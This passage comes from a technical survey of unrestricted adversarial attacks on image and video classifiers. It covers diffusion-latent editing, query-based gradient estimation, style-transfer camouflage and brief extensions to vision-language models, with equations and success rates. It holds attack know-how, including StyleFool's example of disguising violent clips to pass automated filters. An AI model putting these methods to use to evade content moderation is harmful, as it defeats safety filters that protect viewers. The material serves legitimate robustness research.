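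Step 5 closely resembles PGD, with the latent in place of the pixels. ACA accumulates the gradients g from successive rounds into a running direction m:

m ← m + g / ‖g‖₁, then z ← Π[z + μ · sign(m)]

The projection Π keeps the noisy latent within a set distance of its starting value. Tracing the gradient back through dozens of denoising steps takes a lot of memory, so ACA skips them. It computes the gradient at the end of denoising and applies a scaled copy at the start.

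The number of inverted steps affects what an attack can change, because the noisiest steps set a picture's layout and the last ones refine its detail. DiffAttack inverts only the last few steps (5 out of 20 in a later reproduction), so the attack begins when the layout is mostly in place.

A small change to the latent can change the picture a lot. According to *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for collecting independent human ratings of adversarial images, DiffAttack controls this with the diffusion model's attention maps. Self-attention maps record which parts of the picture the model relates to one another, so keeping them stable preserves the layout. Cross-attention maps link words in the prompt to regions of the picture. DiffAttack also disrupts the model's attention to the subject, to try to make the changes fool other networks. *SCA* (2024) instead guides the edit with a multimodal language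 model's description of the photograph.

A third approach fits the diffusion model to the photograph before the attack begins. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called APA, which trains a small set of extra weights on that one photograph using the ordinary noise-prediction loss. The model then tends to reproduce the photograph even from a disturbed latent.

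Jiang and colleagues separate the two stages because the goals conflict. When they combined a similarity penalty and the attack in one objective, a heavier penalty preserved the photograph better but weakened the attack.

The attack stage has two additions. The first applies the classifier's gradient at individual denoising steps as well as to the starting latent. The second averages the gradient over previews from different steps, so that the attack relies less on features specific to one network. With ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, as the substitute, the basic attack fooled other networks 48.3% of the time. The first addition alone raised this rate to 54.9%, the second alone to 62.4%, and both together to 75.3%. Tracing the gradient through the denoising steps instead of skipping them raised the rate further, to 88.0%.

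### Steering the denoising process

Synthesis has no photograph to invert, so the attack acts while the picture takes shape. AdvDiff adds a second influence to a model that already draws the requested class. At each step, the gradient of a target classifier nudges the unfinished picture towards a wrong label. In Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, a closely related update is

x̃ₜ₋₁ = x̄ₜ₋₁ + σₜ² · s · ∇ log p_f(y_wrong | x̄ₜ₋₁)

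where x̄ₜ₋₁ is the ordinary result of the denoising step, σₜ² the amount of randomness at that step, and s the strength of the nudge. ScoreAdv runs the whole process three times, and after each run it shifts the starting noise in the direction that favours the wrong label.

ScoreAdv can also imitate a reference photograph, which combines synthesis with editing. A saliency map marks the regions that matter most to the classifier's correct answer. At each step, the attack copies those regions from an equally noisy version of the photograph, so most of the change falls elsewhere. In a photograph of a dog on a lawn, for example, this would tend to alter the lawn and preserve the dog.

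In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) raise a serious objection to steering with a classifier's gradient. They generated pictures with and without AdvDiff's gradient steering and found that each pair differed only by what amounted to an ordinary norm-bounded perturbation. They attribute this to the diffusion model pulling the picture towards natural images while the gradient pulls it towards the nearest region that the classifier mislabels. For ordinary classifiers, such regions lie imperceptibly close to natural images, so the process settles in one of them. An attack that appears to search the manifold can therefore end up just off it, where PGD also finds adversarial examples.

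Collins and colleagues tried to avoid those regions by averaging the classifier's outputs over transformed copies of the preview, because small perturbations often stop working after a crop or a rotation. The gradient still pushed the picture off the manifold if no natural error lay near the starting point.

Their solution draws on how classifiers fail on real photographs. A network that has learned to associate sharks with open water may mislabel a shark lying on sand. NatADiff therefore steers towards pictures that contain features of the wrong class, using a prompt that names both classes. With v_y as the direction in which the prompt for the true class changes the noise prediction, and v_both as the direction for the joint prompt, the prediction becomes

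ε_θ(xₜ, t) + ω(1 − μ) · v_y + μρ · v_both

The weights ω and ρ set the strength of the two prompts, and μ sets the balance between them. Collins and colleagues start with μ at 0.2 and raise it after failed attempts. They also add noise back at intervals and repeat the affected steps so that the diffusion model can repair damage.

NatADiff can target a random wrong class or the class whose name is closest in meaning to the requested class. Similar classes give more convincing pictures. Mixing the two classes can also make the label wrong. In one example, the requested class is "burger" and the wrong class is "banana". If a banana became the main subject, "banana" would be the correct answer.

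### Querying the target directly

All of these attacks need gradients, so against a black-box target they depend on a substitute network. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) queried the target directly instead of using a substitute. Their attack needs the target's class probabilities but not its weights.

It follows the editing recipe up to the gradient step and then estimates the gradient by trial and error. The most successful version makes random changes uₖ to the latent, decodes each result and measures how much it raises S, the log-probability of the likeliest wrong class:

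ĝ = (1/qη) Σₖ [S(x + η·uₖ) − S(x)] · uₖ

q is the number of trial changes and η is their size. The estimate adds the changes that help the attack and subtracts those that hurt it. The attack then moves every number in the latent by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of ĝ. It does this at the starting latent and after each of five denoising steps, using up to 120 queries each time, for a maximum of 720 per image.

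Chen and colleagues also tried steering the denoising towards the class that the target classifier ranked second. Strong steering cut the target classifiers' average accuracy from 12.1% to 6.1%, but it made the pictures less natural and could add features of the other class. Searching instead for a slight change to the original prompt damaged the pictures less.

### A latent attack with a pixel limit

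Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, use Stable Diffusion's autoencoder without the denoising model. They encode a photograph, adjust the code for 150 steps and decode it. The attack minimises

−E[ L(f(t(dec(z))), y) ] + λ · average of max(|x̃ᵢ − xᵢ| − ε, 0)

The first part raises the classifier's loss, averaged over random resizings and crops t. The second penalises any pixel value that moves by more than ε, which Shaar and colleagues set at 16/255. Every ten steps, they also slightly blur the change to the code.

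The penalty places Latent Transfer Attack between norm-bounded and unrestricted attacks. It searches a latent space but also counts pixel distance, as PGD does. Unlike PGD, it has no projection to enforce the limit, and its images often exceed it. The evidence is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which expresses the typical pixel change on a logarithmic scale. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1,

typical change = 10^(−PSNR/20)

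If no pixel value changes by more than 16/255, the altered image has a PSNR of at least 24.05. Shaar and colleagues report an average PSNR of 22.26, which corresponds to a typical pixel change of about 20/255.

The penalty in Latent Transfer Attack also has very little effect. Adding it changed the success rate from 90.3% to 89.9% and the PSNR from 22.06 to 22.26. The periodic blurring preserved image quality far more, though it weakened the attack. For most purposes, then, Latent Transfer Attack belongs with the unrestricted attacks.

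### Success rates and image quality

All five recent methods target ImageNet classifiers, which choose among a thousand classes. Their authors use two main measures of image quality, both based on a network's activations:

- Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two collections of images. A low FID means that the attacked pictures resemble real photographs as a group. It does not show whether any one picture has kept its subject.
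- LPIPS compares an altered picture with its original. Identical pictures score 0.

The white-box rates in the table are for attacks on ResNet-50. The transfer rates are averages over the other networks for attacks that used only ResNet-50's gradients. NatADiff's figures are for similar wrong classes, and APA's are for the version with full gradients.

| Attack | What it adjusts | Classifiers tested | Success rate | Image quality |
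|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScoreAdv, Huang and Tang | The picture at each denoising step, and the starting noise | 10 | 97.6% white-box, 51.2% transfer | FID 44.9, LPIPS 0.124 |
| APA, Jiang and colleagues | The noisy latent of a photograph | 10 | 99.7% white-box, 88.0% transfer | LPIPS 0.23 |
| NatADiff, Collins and colleagues | The denoising path from random noise | 9 | 99.3% white-box, 64.3% transfer | FID 51.4 |
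| Latent Transfer Attack, Shaar and colleagues | The autoencoder's code for a photograph | 9 | 100% white-box, 88.7% transfer | FID 96.9, LPIPS 0.235 |
| Query attack, Chen and colleagues | The latent at each of the last denoising steps | 11, plus 4 adversarially trained | 87.9% with 720 queries | FID 59.6, LPIPS 0.107 |

With white-box access, nearly every adversarial image fools the classifier, so transfer rates are a better way to compare the methods. These rates also depend on the substitute, the model used to create the images. APA's transfer rate was 88.0% from ResNet-50 but 74.8% from a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and compares them. Latent Transfer Attack's rate rose from 88.7% to 98.3% with the older network VGG-16 as the substitute.

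The rows can't be ranked fairly because each group chose its own targets, and FID depends on the reference photographs and the number of pictures used. For example, DiffAttack, which several groups used for comparison, has an FID of 48.6 in Huang and Tang's tests and 65.4 in those of Chen and colleagues. Some success rates also include images that the classifier got wrong before any attack, typically 5% to 10% of the total.

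Chen and colleagues provide a better comparison of some of the methods because they ran them on the same eleven classifiers: five convolutional networks, four vision transformers and two MLP-Mixer networks, which have a simpler design. For the attacks that rely on transfer, the figures are averages over different substitute models.

| Attack | Accuracy left | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 57.8 | – |
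| DiffAttack | 39.4% | 65.4 | 0.143 |
| ACA | 38.6% | 64.8 | 0.386 |
| NatADiff | 34.3% | 66.1 | no original to compare |
| APA, skipped gradient | 28.0% | 65.2 | 0.250 |
| APA, full gradient | 17.7% | 72.0 | 0.220 |
| Query attack, 720 queries | 12.1% | 59.6 | 0.107 |

The query attack did best on every measure here, but it had the most information. A service that reports only its top answer, or that blocks a user after a few dozen similar uploads, would stop it. Chen and colleagues tested an older attack that needs only the top answer. With 360 queries, it reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 37.9%, compared with 20.8% for their own method. The older attack's pictures lay so close to the classifier's decision boundary that many reverted to the correct label when saved in ordinary 8-bit format.

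The other results show a trade-off. APA with full gradients fooled more classifiers than the version that skips them, but its pictures had a worse FID. DiffAttack stayed close to the original photographs and was the weakest attack in the table. ACA often redrew the scene, and in one picture it added an aircraft.

Attacks with no pixel limit do not always move an image far. The PSNR figures allow a rough check:

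| Attack | PSNR | Typical pixel change |
|---|---|---|
| ScoreAdv with a reference photograph | 30.8 | 7/255 |
| Query attack, 720 queries | 23.3 | 17/255 |
| DiffAttack | 22.5 | 19/255 |
| APA, full gradient | 21.1 | 22/255 |
| ACA | 18.0 | 32/255 |

Brightening a photograph by 0.1, as in the earlier example, changes every value by about 25/255. Only ACA changes the image more than that. ScoreAdv's typical change is smaller than the customary 8/255 limit for CIFAR-10, although individual pixels may change much more. In Huang and Tang's own tests, PGD changed the pixels about twice as much as ScoreAdv. These methods therefore use only part of the freedom that an attacker gains when the norm limit is dropped.

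### Why generated pictures are only near the manifold

A generator only approximates the image manifold, and the approximation fails in several ways. Even so, papers on these attacks often describe the results as natural images or as points on the manifold.

Encoding and decoding a photograph to edit it introduces errors unrelated to the attack. Shaar and colleagues passed photographs through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder without attacking them. The reconstructions had an average PSNR of 25.98 dB, a typical pixel change of about 13/255, and classifiers mislabelled 10.2% of them.

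The latent space also contains codes that no photograph would produce. At a resolution of 256 by 256 pixels, Stable Diffusion's autoencoder reduces 196,608 numbers to 4,096, whereas Stutz and colleagues' generator used only ten. The decoder will turn any 4,096 numbers into a picture, and an optimiser searches for the combinations that most harm a classifier, whether or not a photograph would produce them. In Shaar and colleagues' tests, the attack raised FID from 34.6 for the unattacked reconstructions to 96.9. In a study, eight participants judged 19% of the attacked pictures to be originals, compared with 91.5% of the untouched photographs and 57% of DiffAttack's pictures. Shaar and colleagues show that their changes are smooth and follow the shapes in the picture, but smooth changes can still produce an image unlike any photograph.

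Each denoising step in a diffusion model pulls the picture back towards what the model has learned, which helps keep it from drifting away, but steering works against that pull. Collins and colleagues note that even ordinary steering by prompt departs from the learned distribution, and a classifier's gradient pushes the picture further away. When they attacked a large vision transformer, aiming for random wrong classes, the pictures developed visible defects and FID rose to 88.0. They concede that these defects inflated the success rate.

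An experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that meaningful changes contribute little to their attack's success. Steering towards the target classifier's second-choice label alone left ResNet-50 with 85.2% accuracy, while trial-and-error changes to the latent alone left it with 20.8%. The steering was fairly mild, so stronger semantic changes might have more effect. Still, most of the errors came from changes fitted to the particular classifier, as in PGD.

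They also ran a simplified version on points in a plane, drawn from three overlapping clusters whose true distribution is known. The latent attack alone fooled the classifier in 10% of runs, because denoising kept pulling the points back towards their own cluster. Adding steering towards the second choice raised the success rate to 100%. But a point that moves far enough towards another cluster really belongs to it, so some of those successes may not be on-manifold adversarial examples in Stutz and colleagues' sense.

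Transfer to other networks is indirect evidence that an error is not specific to one network. In the tests by Collins and colleagues, PGD images made with ResNet-50 fooled the other networks 7.3% of the time, hardly more than the 5.7% error rate on clean photographs. NatADiff's rate of 64.3% suggests that its images exploit features many networks share. However, an image with the wrong subject or obvious defects would also fool many networks, so transfer cannot establish that an image is natural.

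Collins and colleagues also compared their pictures with ImageNet-A, a collection of real photographs that classifiers get wrong, using FID (lower is closer). When NatADiff aimed for random wrong classes, its FID was 77.3, much better than the 92.4 for plain classifier steering. When it aimed for similar classes, its attacks transferred better to other networks, but its pictures resembled the natural errors less, with an FID of 95.9, slightly worse than the 92.7 for plain steering.

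These attacks show that classifiers with high test accuracy make many errors on pictures near the manifold. To show that a particular error is on the manifold, a researcher would also need to know that the picture is a plausible photograph and that its label is still correct.

### Vision-language models

*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) surveys fifty papers, including eighteen on image classifiers and ten on vision-language models, which take a picture and a text prompt and output text. The survey separates attacks that use the diffusion model's internal gradients from attacks that use the model only to generate a picture. AdvDiffVLM, an attack on vision-language models, uses gradients to steer the denoising process.

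Recent work has extended the classifier methods to vision-language models. Jiang and colleagues adapted APA to visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about a picture. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) makes diffusion-based changes to photographs to protect privacy, since vision-language models can often infer where a photograph was taken.

Attack success rates measured on classifiers do not apply to vision-language models. A classifier outputs one of a fixed set of labels, so a small shift in probability can produce a clear error. A vision-language model can give an uncertain answer, describe several objects or use the rest of the scene to correct a mistake, and a tester has to decide which replies count as wrong.

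## Repainting an image in another style

The attacks in the last section relied on a generator, but many art-style attacks use neural style transfer, which makes a photograph look like a painting while keeping its layout.

### Separate measures of content and style

*A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015) introduced neural style transfer. It used the activations of VGG-19, a convolutional network trained to recognise objects, to measure content and style separately. Each channel in a layer of such a network records how strongly one feature is present at every location in the image.

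To compare the content of two images, Gatys and colleagues compare activations location by location. If Fᵢₖ is the activation of channel i at location k in the new image, and Pᵢₖ the same activation in the photograph, the content loss is

L_content = ½ Σ (Fᵢₖ − Pᵢₖ)²

For style, they first compute a table called the Gram matrix, which has one entry for each pair of channels:

Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ · Fⱼₖ

An entry is large if channels i and j tend to be active in the same places. The sum runs over all locations, so the matrix does not record where those places are. With A as the Gram matrix of the painting, N as the number of channels and M as the number of locations, the style loss for one layer is

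L_style = 1/(4N²M²) · Σ (Gᵢⱼ − Aᵢⱼ)²

Suppose a layer has only two channels, one for stripes and one for the colour orange, and four locations running from left to right.

| Image | Stripes | Orange | G₁₁ | G₁₂ | G₂₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: orange stripes on the left | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B: grey stripes on the left, plain orange on the right | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
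| C: orange stripes on the right | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A and C have the same Gram matrix, so their style loss is 0, although every activation differs and their content loss is 4. A and B are closer in content, with a loss of 2, but their style loss is 8/256, or about 0.03. Only G₁₂ distinguishes their Gram matrices, because it depends on whether the stripes are orange. A and B have the same average and spread in each channel, which some later attacks change directly.

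To repaint a photograph, Gatys and colleagues start from random noise and adjust the pixels to minimise

α · L_content + β · L_style

They compute the content loss from one deep layer and the style loss from five layers, ranging from shallow to deep. Their best-known example shows the Tübingen riverfront in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*.

The choice of content layer affects how much of the photograph survives. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2016), in *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that a shallow layer preserves fine detail, so the painting's texture looks laid over the photograph. With a deep layer, edges and colours change to suit the painting. If the style weight β is large enough, hardly any of the photograph remains. This is a problem for an attacker, because neither loss measures whether people can still recognise the subject.

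Some researchers perturb images to keep others from imitating an artist's work through style transfer, not to fool a classifier. *Artwork Protection Against Neural Style Transfer Using Locally Adaptive Adversarial Color Attack*, by Guo, Dong and colleagues, is one example.

### The "art attack" on 200 cats

The simplest style attack is to repaint a photograph and see whether a classifier still recognises it. In 2018 Vinay Prabhu and a co-author, Whaley, tried this on IBM's commercial Watson Visual Recognition service. *Cats to crazy quilts* (Prabhu, 2018) describes the experiment.

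Optimising each picture from noise is slow, so Prabhu used a network that applies a style in a single pass. Ghiasi, Lee and colleagues (2017) trained the network on about 80,000 paintings and described it in *Exploring the structure of a real-time, arbitrary neural artistic stylization network*. The interpolation weight controls the strength of the effect, from 0, where the photograph keeps its own look, to 1, where it takes on the full style.

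Prabhu first raised the weight gradually on one photograph of a cat. Up to a weight of 0.1, Watson labelled it a cat with a confidence of 0.97 to 0.99. At 0.15, its top labels were "cellophane", "moth" and "invertebrate". Prabhu describes the pictures at 0.1 and 0.15 as virtually indistinguishable by eye, although some pixel values differed by 0.125, or about 32/255, which is eight times the customary limit for ImageNet.

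For the main test, Prabhu picked 200 cat photographs at random from a public collection of cat and dog pictures and applied the same texture to each, at a weight of 0.125. Watson's top label was wrong for 195 of the 200 (97.5%), and its confidence was high in most cases. It labelled more than half of the pictures "crazy quilt", "camouflage", "mosaic" or "patchwork".

Prabhu did not optimize these images against Watson. Prabhu used no gradients and chose the texture on a hunch that it was the right thing to change. In this respect, the experiment differs from most of the diffusion attacks.

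The experiment is still weak evidence about classifiers in general. It used one texture at one strength, and another texture might have caused far fewer errors. Prabhu also ran the untouched photographs through Watson, but the account doesn't include its accuracy on them, so Watson may have misclassified some of the 195 even before they were restyled.

The labels are a bigger problem. Watson's general model could assign any of thousands of tags, including tags for scenes and colours as well as objects. "Patchwork" is arguably a fair tag for a picture covered in a patchwork pattern. *SCOOTER* warns that an attacker can wrongly claim success by pushing a model towards another valid label, and Prabhu reports no human labels that would rule this out. If the four pattern tags are acceptable, fewer than half of the pictures were clearly misclassified.

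Prabhu was aware of the difficulty and presented the experiment as a question about what a true label is, not as a new attack. Watson labelled a picture of a cat figurine "cat" with a confidence of 0.89, and it isn't obvious that this label was right either.

### The interpolation weight as a semantic limit

Prabhu also proposed using the interpolation weight as a "semantic epsilon", a replacement for the pixel limit ε. An attacker who starts from a photograph x and a style image s could then use any picture in the set

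{ S(x, s, w) : 0 ≤ w ≤ w_max }

where S is the style-transfer network and w_max is the largest weight allowed. Unlike a pixel limit, this restricts how far the look of the picture may change. It would permit a strong but harmless change of texture that a norm ball rules out.

A weight of 0.125 does not correspond to a fixed amount of change in the image. A bold checkerboard would presumably hide more of a cat than a faint paper grain at the same weight, and a different style-transfer network could produce a different picture. The weight also applies only to pictures made with the network, so a tester could not use it to measure the distance between two arbitrary images.

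For w_max to serve as a limit, it would have to be low enough that people still recognize the original subject. Prabhu chose 0.125 so that the pictures would still look like cats, but did not measure the value at which people stop recognizing them. Finding that value would require human judges, and probably a separate test for each kind of texture.

### Borrowing texture from the target class

The art attack left the choice of texture to chance. Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, instead searched for textures and colours that make a classifier give a chosen wrong answer. Their texture attack, tAdv, minimises

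α · L_texture(x, s) + β · L(f(x), t)

where x is the picture under attack, s the source of the texture, f the classifier and t the wrong class. The first term pulls the picture's texture towards that of s, and the second pulls the classifier's answer towards t.

The texture term is a variant of Gatys and colleagues' style loss. It compares channels in neighbouring layers of VGG-19 rather than within one layer, an approach developed in *Improved Style Transfer by Respecting Inter-layer Correlations* (2018):

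Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ fᵢₚ · U(f′)ⱼₚ

Here f and f′ are the activations of the finer and coarser layers, p is a location, and U enlarges the coarser layer to match the finer one. Bhattad and colleagues found that this made the pictures more natural and the amount of texture easier to control.

The search starts from the photograph instead of from noise, uses no content loss, and stops early, after 14 small steps in the standard version. A longer version runs up to three rounds of 14 steps and stops once the classifier is more than 90% confident in the wrong class. Without such limits, the photograph starts to look like a painting.

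The source of the texture also matters. A randomly chosen image left obvious traces, and an image from the target class did better. The best choice was the target-class image whose features were closest to the photograph's. For example, to make a classifier mistake a lighthouse for a nautilus, the attacker would look for the nautilus picture most like that lighthouse.

This makes the attack less noticeable, but it also gives the picture some real evidence for the wrong class. The texture is faint enough that a person would still see a lighthouse. It is hard to tell how much of the classifier's error comes from the borrowed texture and how much from the second term, which can exploit any weakness in the classifier. Bhattad and colleagues weighted that term at 0.001 and the texture at 250 so that texture would dominate the gradient.

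### Recolouring a photograph

Bhattad and colleagues' other attack, cAdv, changes only colour. It uses a network that colours black-and-white photographs, guided by hints from a user, such as a dab of red on an umbrella. The attacker removes the colour from a photograph and searches for hints that lead the network to a misleading version:

min over h, M of L( f( C(x_L, h, M) ), t )

C is the colouring network, x_L is the photograph's lightness, h contains the colours of the hints, and M is a mask that gives their positions. Since the lightness stays fixed, the result should look almost the same as the original in black and white.

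Some colours are safer to change than others, because an umbrella can be any colour but a road is nearly always grey. To find the areas that are safe to change, Bhattad and colleagues divide the photograph into eight groups of similar colours and measure how uncertain the colouring network is about each. They then place 50 hints with the true colours in the groups where the network is most certain, using four of the eight groups in the version they recommend.

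They also tried altering the colouring network's weights, which removes most of these restraints. The pictures looked unnatural, but the colour changes seemed related to the wrong class. When that class was a golf cart, the whole picture took on a green tint, like the grass in most golf-cart photographs. A grey road turned blue when the class was tench, a fish, though the car on the road was still plainly visible.

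Bhattad and colleagues tested both attacks on ImageNet photographs from ten dissimilar classes, using only those the classifier had labelled correctly. The table gives success rates for pictures made with ResNet-50. It includes two older attacks that keep pixel changes small, one by Kurakin and colleagues and one by Carlini and Wagner.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
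| Kurakin and colleagues | 100% | 17.3% | 13.0% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 98.9% | 16.5% | 11.0% |
| tAdv | 99.0% | 24.5% | 34.8% |
| cAdv | 99.8% | 28.6% | 31.0% |

All four attacks almost always succeed when they have access to the network. The new attacks transfer better, although most of their pictures still fail to fool a second network. The 34.8% for tAdv on VGG-19 may overstate how well tAdv transfers, because it takes its texture measurements from a VGG-19. But cAdv, which does not use a VGG-19, also did slightly better on VGG-19 than on DenseNet-121.

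An attack that searches over colours needs some flexibility to make the classifier output a chosen class. An earlier attack by Hosseini and Poovendran adjusts only two numbers, the shifts in hue and saturation applied to the whole image. In tests by Bhattad and colleagues, it produced the chosen class 1.2% of the time.

### Style attacks without access to the target

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Samples Based on Non-semantic Feature Clusters Substitution*, Zhou, Pei and Zhan (2022) returned to plain style transfer but chose the style more carefully than Prabhu had. They worked with the small images of CIFAR-10 and made their pictures without using the target network. They looked for associations that a classifier might have learned by accident. For example, one of their networks labelled a picture of a forest without animals "deer".

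To find suitable styles, they trained two helper networks, one on features that survive small pixel changes and one on features that don't. They picked style images that both networks confidently assigned to the wrong class. They then minimised a content loss plus a style loss, which compares the mean and spread of each channel instead of the full Gram matrix. They capped the content loss to try to preserve the subject.

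The results depended on how the target had learned:

| Target network | Style transfer | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, normal training | 95.9% | 99.0% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training with PGD | 78.3% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-18, interpolated adversarial training | 78.4% | 55.2% |

PGD fooled the normally trained network slightly more often than style transfer did, but style transfer fooled the two networks trained to resist attacks much more often. These rates may include images that were misclassified before the attack, and the network trained with PGD mislabels 16.5% of ordinary test images. At 32 by 32 pixels, a new texture can also hide much of what identifies an animal.

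Bhattad and colleagues' results suggest that a new texture alone does not defeat adversarial training. Their standard tAdv images, made with ResNet-50, fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-152 only 2.1% of the time. Recolouring reached 19.4% at best. Their task was harder because they aimed for a chosen wrong class on a different network, and they deliberately kept the texture faint.

### Styled patches on physical objects

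An attacker who wants to fool a classifier through a camera can't rely on faint changes, because printing and photographing a picture tends to destroy them. Larger changes survive better but look suspicious. *Adversarial Camouflage* (Duan, Ma and colleagues, 2020) introduces AdvCam, a method that uses style transfer to disguise a large change as something ordinary, such as rust on a sign or a logo on a shirt.

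The attacker marks a region of the photograph, picks a style image and minimises

L_style + L_content + L_smooth + λ · L_adv

- L_style compares the Gram matrices of the new picture and the style image, using all the convolutional layers of a network.
- L_content compares deep activations with those of the original photograph. It is optional if the region contains nothing important.
- L_smooth penalises differences between neighbouring pixels.
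- L_adv falls as the classifier's confidence in the true label falls. If the attacker wants a particular wrong label, it also rewards confidence in that label.

After each step, the attacker restores everything outside the marked region. For physical attacks, Duan and colleagues replace the last term with

max over T of λ · L_adv( o + T(x′) )

where T is a random rotation, change of size or shift in colour, and o is a random background. The pattern must therefore work under the least favourable conditions in the sample.

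In a digital test, Duan and colleagues took 150 ImageNet photographs from five classes and tried to get each classified as a specified wrong class, such as a mailbox as an entertainment centre. They took the style from another photograph of the same kind of object, such as a different mailbox. They raised λ in steps until the attack worked or λ reached its maximum. AdvCam succeeded on 122 photographs, or 81%. PGD with a limit of 16/255 succeeded on 132, and an adversarial patch, a conspicuous printed sticker, on 101. In this gray-box set-up, the attacker's network and the target were both VGG-19s that they had trained separately, so the results give little evidence about other designs.

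In a separate test on 2,000 photographs, raising λ improved the attack's success rate by up to 20%, and enlarging the region from 40 by 40 to 120 by 120 pixels improved it by up to 40%. Much of the attack's success therefore comes from the size of the change, which the style mainly serves to hide.

Some of the most striking examples leave the subject unchanged, so there is little doubt about the true label. Adding flowers behind a spaniel made the classifier label the image "bearskin", and altering posters on a wall made it label a parked minivan "traffic light".

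For the physical tests, Duan and colleagues printed their patterns on ordinary paper and took 20 photographs from different angles and distances. The classifier labelled a pattern styled as tree bark "street sign", a jersey with a Pikachu logo "Irish terrier", and a street sign with painted stains "barbershop". PGD failed on the jersey even when it could change pixel values by half their full range. Duan and colleagues selected these successes and report no overall success rate.

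A success rate for photographed images would be useful, because an attack can work much less often on photographs than on digital images. *STROKE* (2026) tests an attack that covers a small part of a picture with simple shapes. It changed the classifier's answer for 99% of digital images but only 46% of photographed ones, even though the camera was always 20 cm away and never tilted.

### Stylised video

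Style transfer can also be the first stage of a longer attack. *StyleFool* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) uses it this way against systems that label the action in a short video. The paper's example is an uploader who disguises a violent clip to get it past an automatic filter. The attacker sees only the system's top label and its confidence.

1. Choose a style image. Cao and colleagues reduce the clip and each candidate image to three main colours and pick the candidate whose colours are closest. If the attacker wants a particular wrong label, the candidates come from that class. The attacker also shows each one to the classifier as a motionless video and favours those it confidently assigns to the class.
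2. Repaint the clip. The loss adds up a content term, a Gram-matrix style term and a smoothness term for every frame. A fourth term, the temporal loss, penalises flicker by comparing each frame with the previous one after allowing for motion.
3. Finish with queries. The attacker estimates the gradient by trial and error, then runs PGD. No value may end up more than 0.05 from the *stylised* clip.

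StyleFool therefore limits pixel changes relative to the repainted clip, but not relative to the original. The second stage does not use the classifier's errors. StyleFool fits the attack to the target only through the choice of style and the queries.

Cao and colleagues attacked two video networks, C3D and I3D, using 100 clips from each of two collections, UCF-101 and HMDB-51, with at most 300,000 queries per clip. StyleFool succeeded every time. A version of the query attack by Ilyas and colleagues amounts to StyleFool without the repainting, so comparing the two shows the effect of the repainting.

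| Target and clips | Success with a chosen label: without style / with style | Average queries, chosen label | Average queries, any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, UCF-101 | 62% / 100% | over 209,847 / 65,066 | 24,202 / 3,811 |
| C3D, HMDB-51 | 96% / 100% | over 96,563 / 35,232 | 6,631 / 1,526 |
| I3D, UCF-101 | 95% / 100% | over 91,495 / 30,876 | 25,187 / 6,643 |
| I3D, HMDB-51 | 100% / 100% | 64,047 / 23,556 | 7,234 / 2,013 |

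When the attacker would accept any wrong label, both attacks always succeeded, and repainting reduced the number of queries by about 70% to 85%. More than half of the repainted UCF-101 clips fooled C3D before the attacker made any further change. C3D mislabels about 15% of ordinary UCF-101 clips, so its usual errors can't explain most of these mistakes.

The choice of style made less difference than the repainting itself. In a smaller test on UCF-101 clips, attacks aiming for a chosen label took 52,285 queries on average with random styles and 44,096 with Cao and colleagues' selection method. Matching colours alone raised the average to 77,642. The selection method mainly improves appearance, since random styles produced odd colours and textures.

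Attacks with a chosen label start with a real clip from the wrong class and move it towards the stylised clip while keeping the wrong label. When Cao and colleagues raised the final limit from 0.05 to 0.20, the average number of queries needed to attack C3D on UCF-101 fell from 65,066 to 6,553, but traces of the other clip became visible. These attacks need careful interpretation because a video with such traces shows two subjects, which makes the "wrong" label partly correct.

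### Models that describe images in words

Bhattad and colleagues also adapted both of their attacks to a captioning model, which describes an image in a sentence, by adding up the loss for each word the attacker wants to change. In one example, recolouring the image changed "stop sign" in the caption to "cat sitting". In others, they changed only the second word of the caption, to "dog". They present these as demonstrations and give no success rate.

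More recent work often replaces Gram-matrix style transfer with other tools. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) attributes interest in unrestricted attacks to better defences, which small pixel changes increasingly fail to defeat. *IDATA* (2026) uses an invertible diffusion model to make unrestricted adversarial images that transfer between networks.

Fang, Fang and Wang (2026), in *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models*, also use texture, but in a norm-bounded attack. They add the same textured pattern to every image, with an L-infinity limit on its strength, and also change the text prompt. They test this combined attack on four vision-language models: LLaVA, MiniGPT-4, Flamingo and BLIP-2. On MS-COCO photographs, the attack scored between 0.85 and 0.90 overall, while untouched inputs scored between 0.36 and 0.46 on the same measure. Because the pattern is norm-bounded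 and the prompt changes too, these scores do not measure how repainting a photograph in another style would affect the models.

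## Changing the style statistics inside a network

Most of the style attacks above borrow their colours or textures from another picture, but an attacker can also search directly over the numbers that summarise style. In *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack by Style Perturbation*, Xu, Tao and colleagues (2021) did this with the mean and spread of each channel in one layer of a network. The paper also compares the two families directly, by testing this attack against Stutz and colleagues' manifold attack and Prabhu's art attack.

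### Adaptive instance normalisation

The attack builds on a fast form of style transfer that Huang and Belongie (2017) introduced in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*. Adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN) gives each channel of a photograph the mean and spread of the same channel in a painting:

AdaIN(x, y) = σ(y) · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(y)

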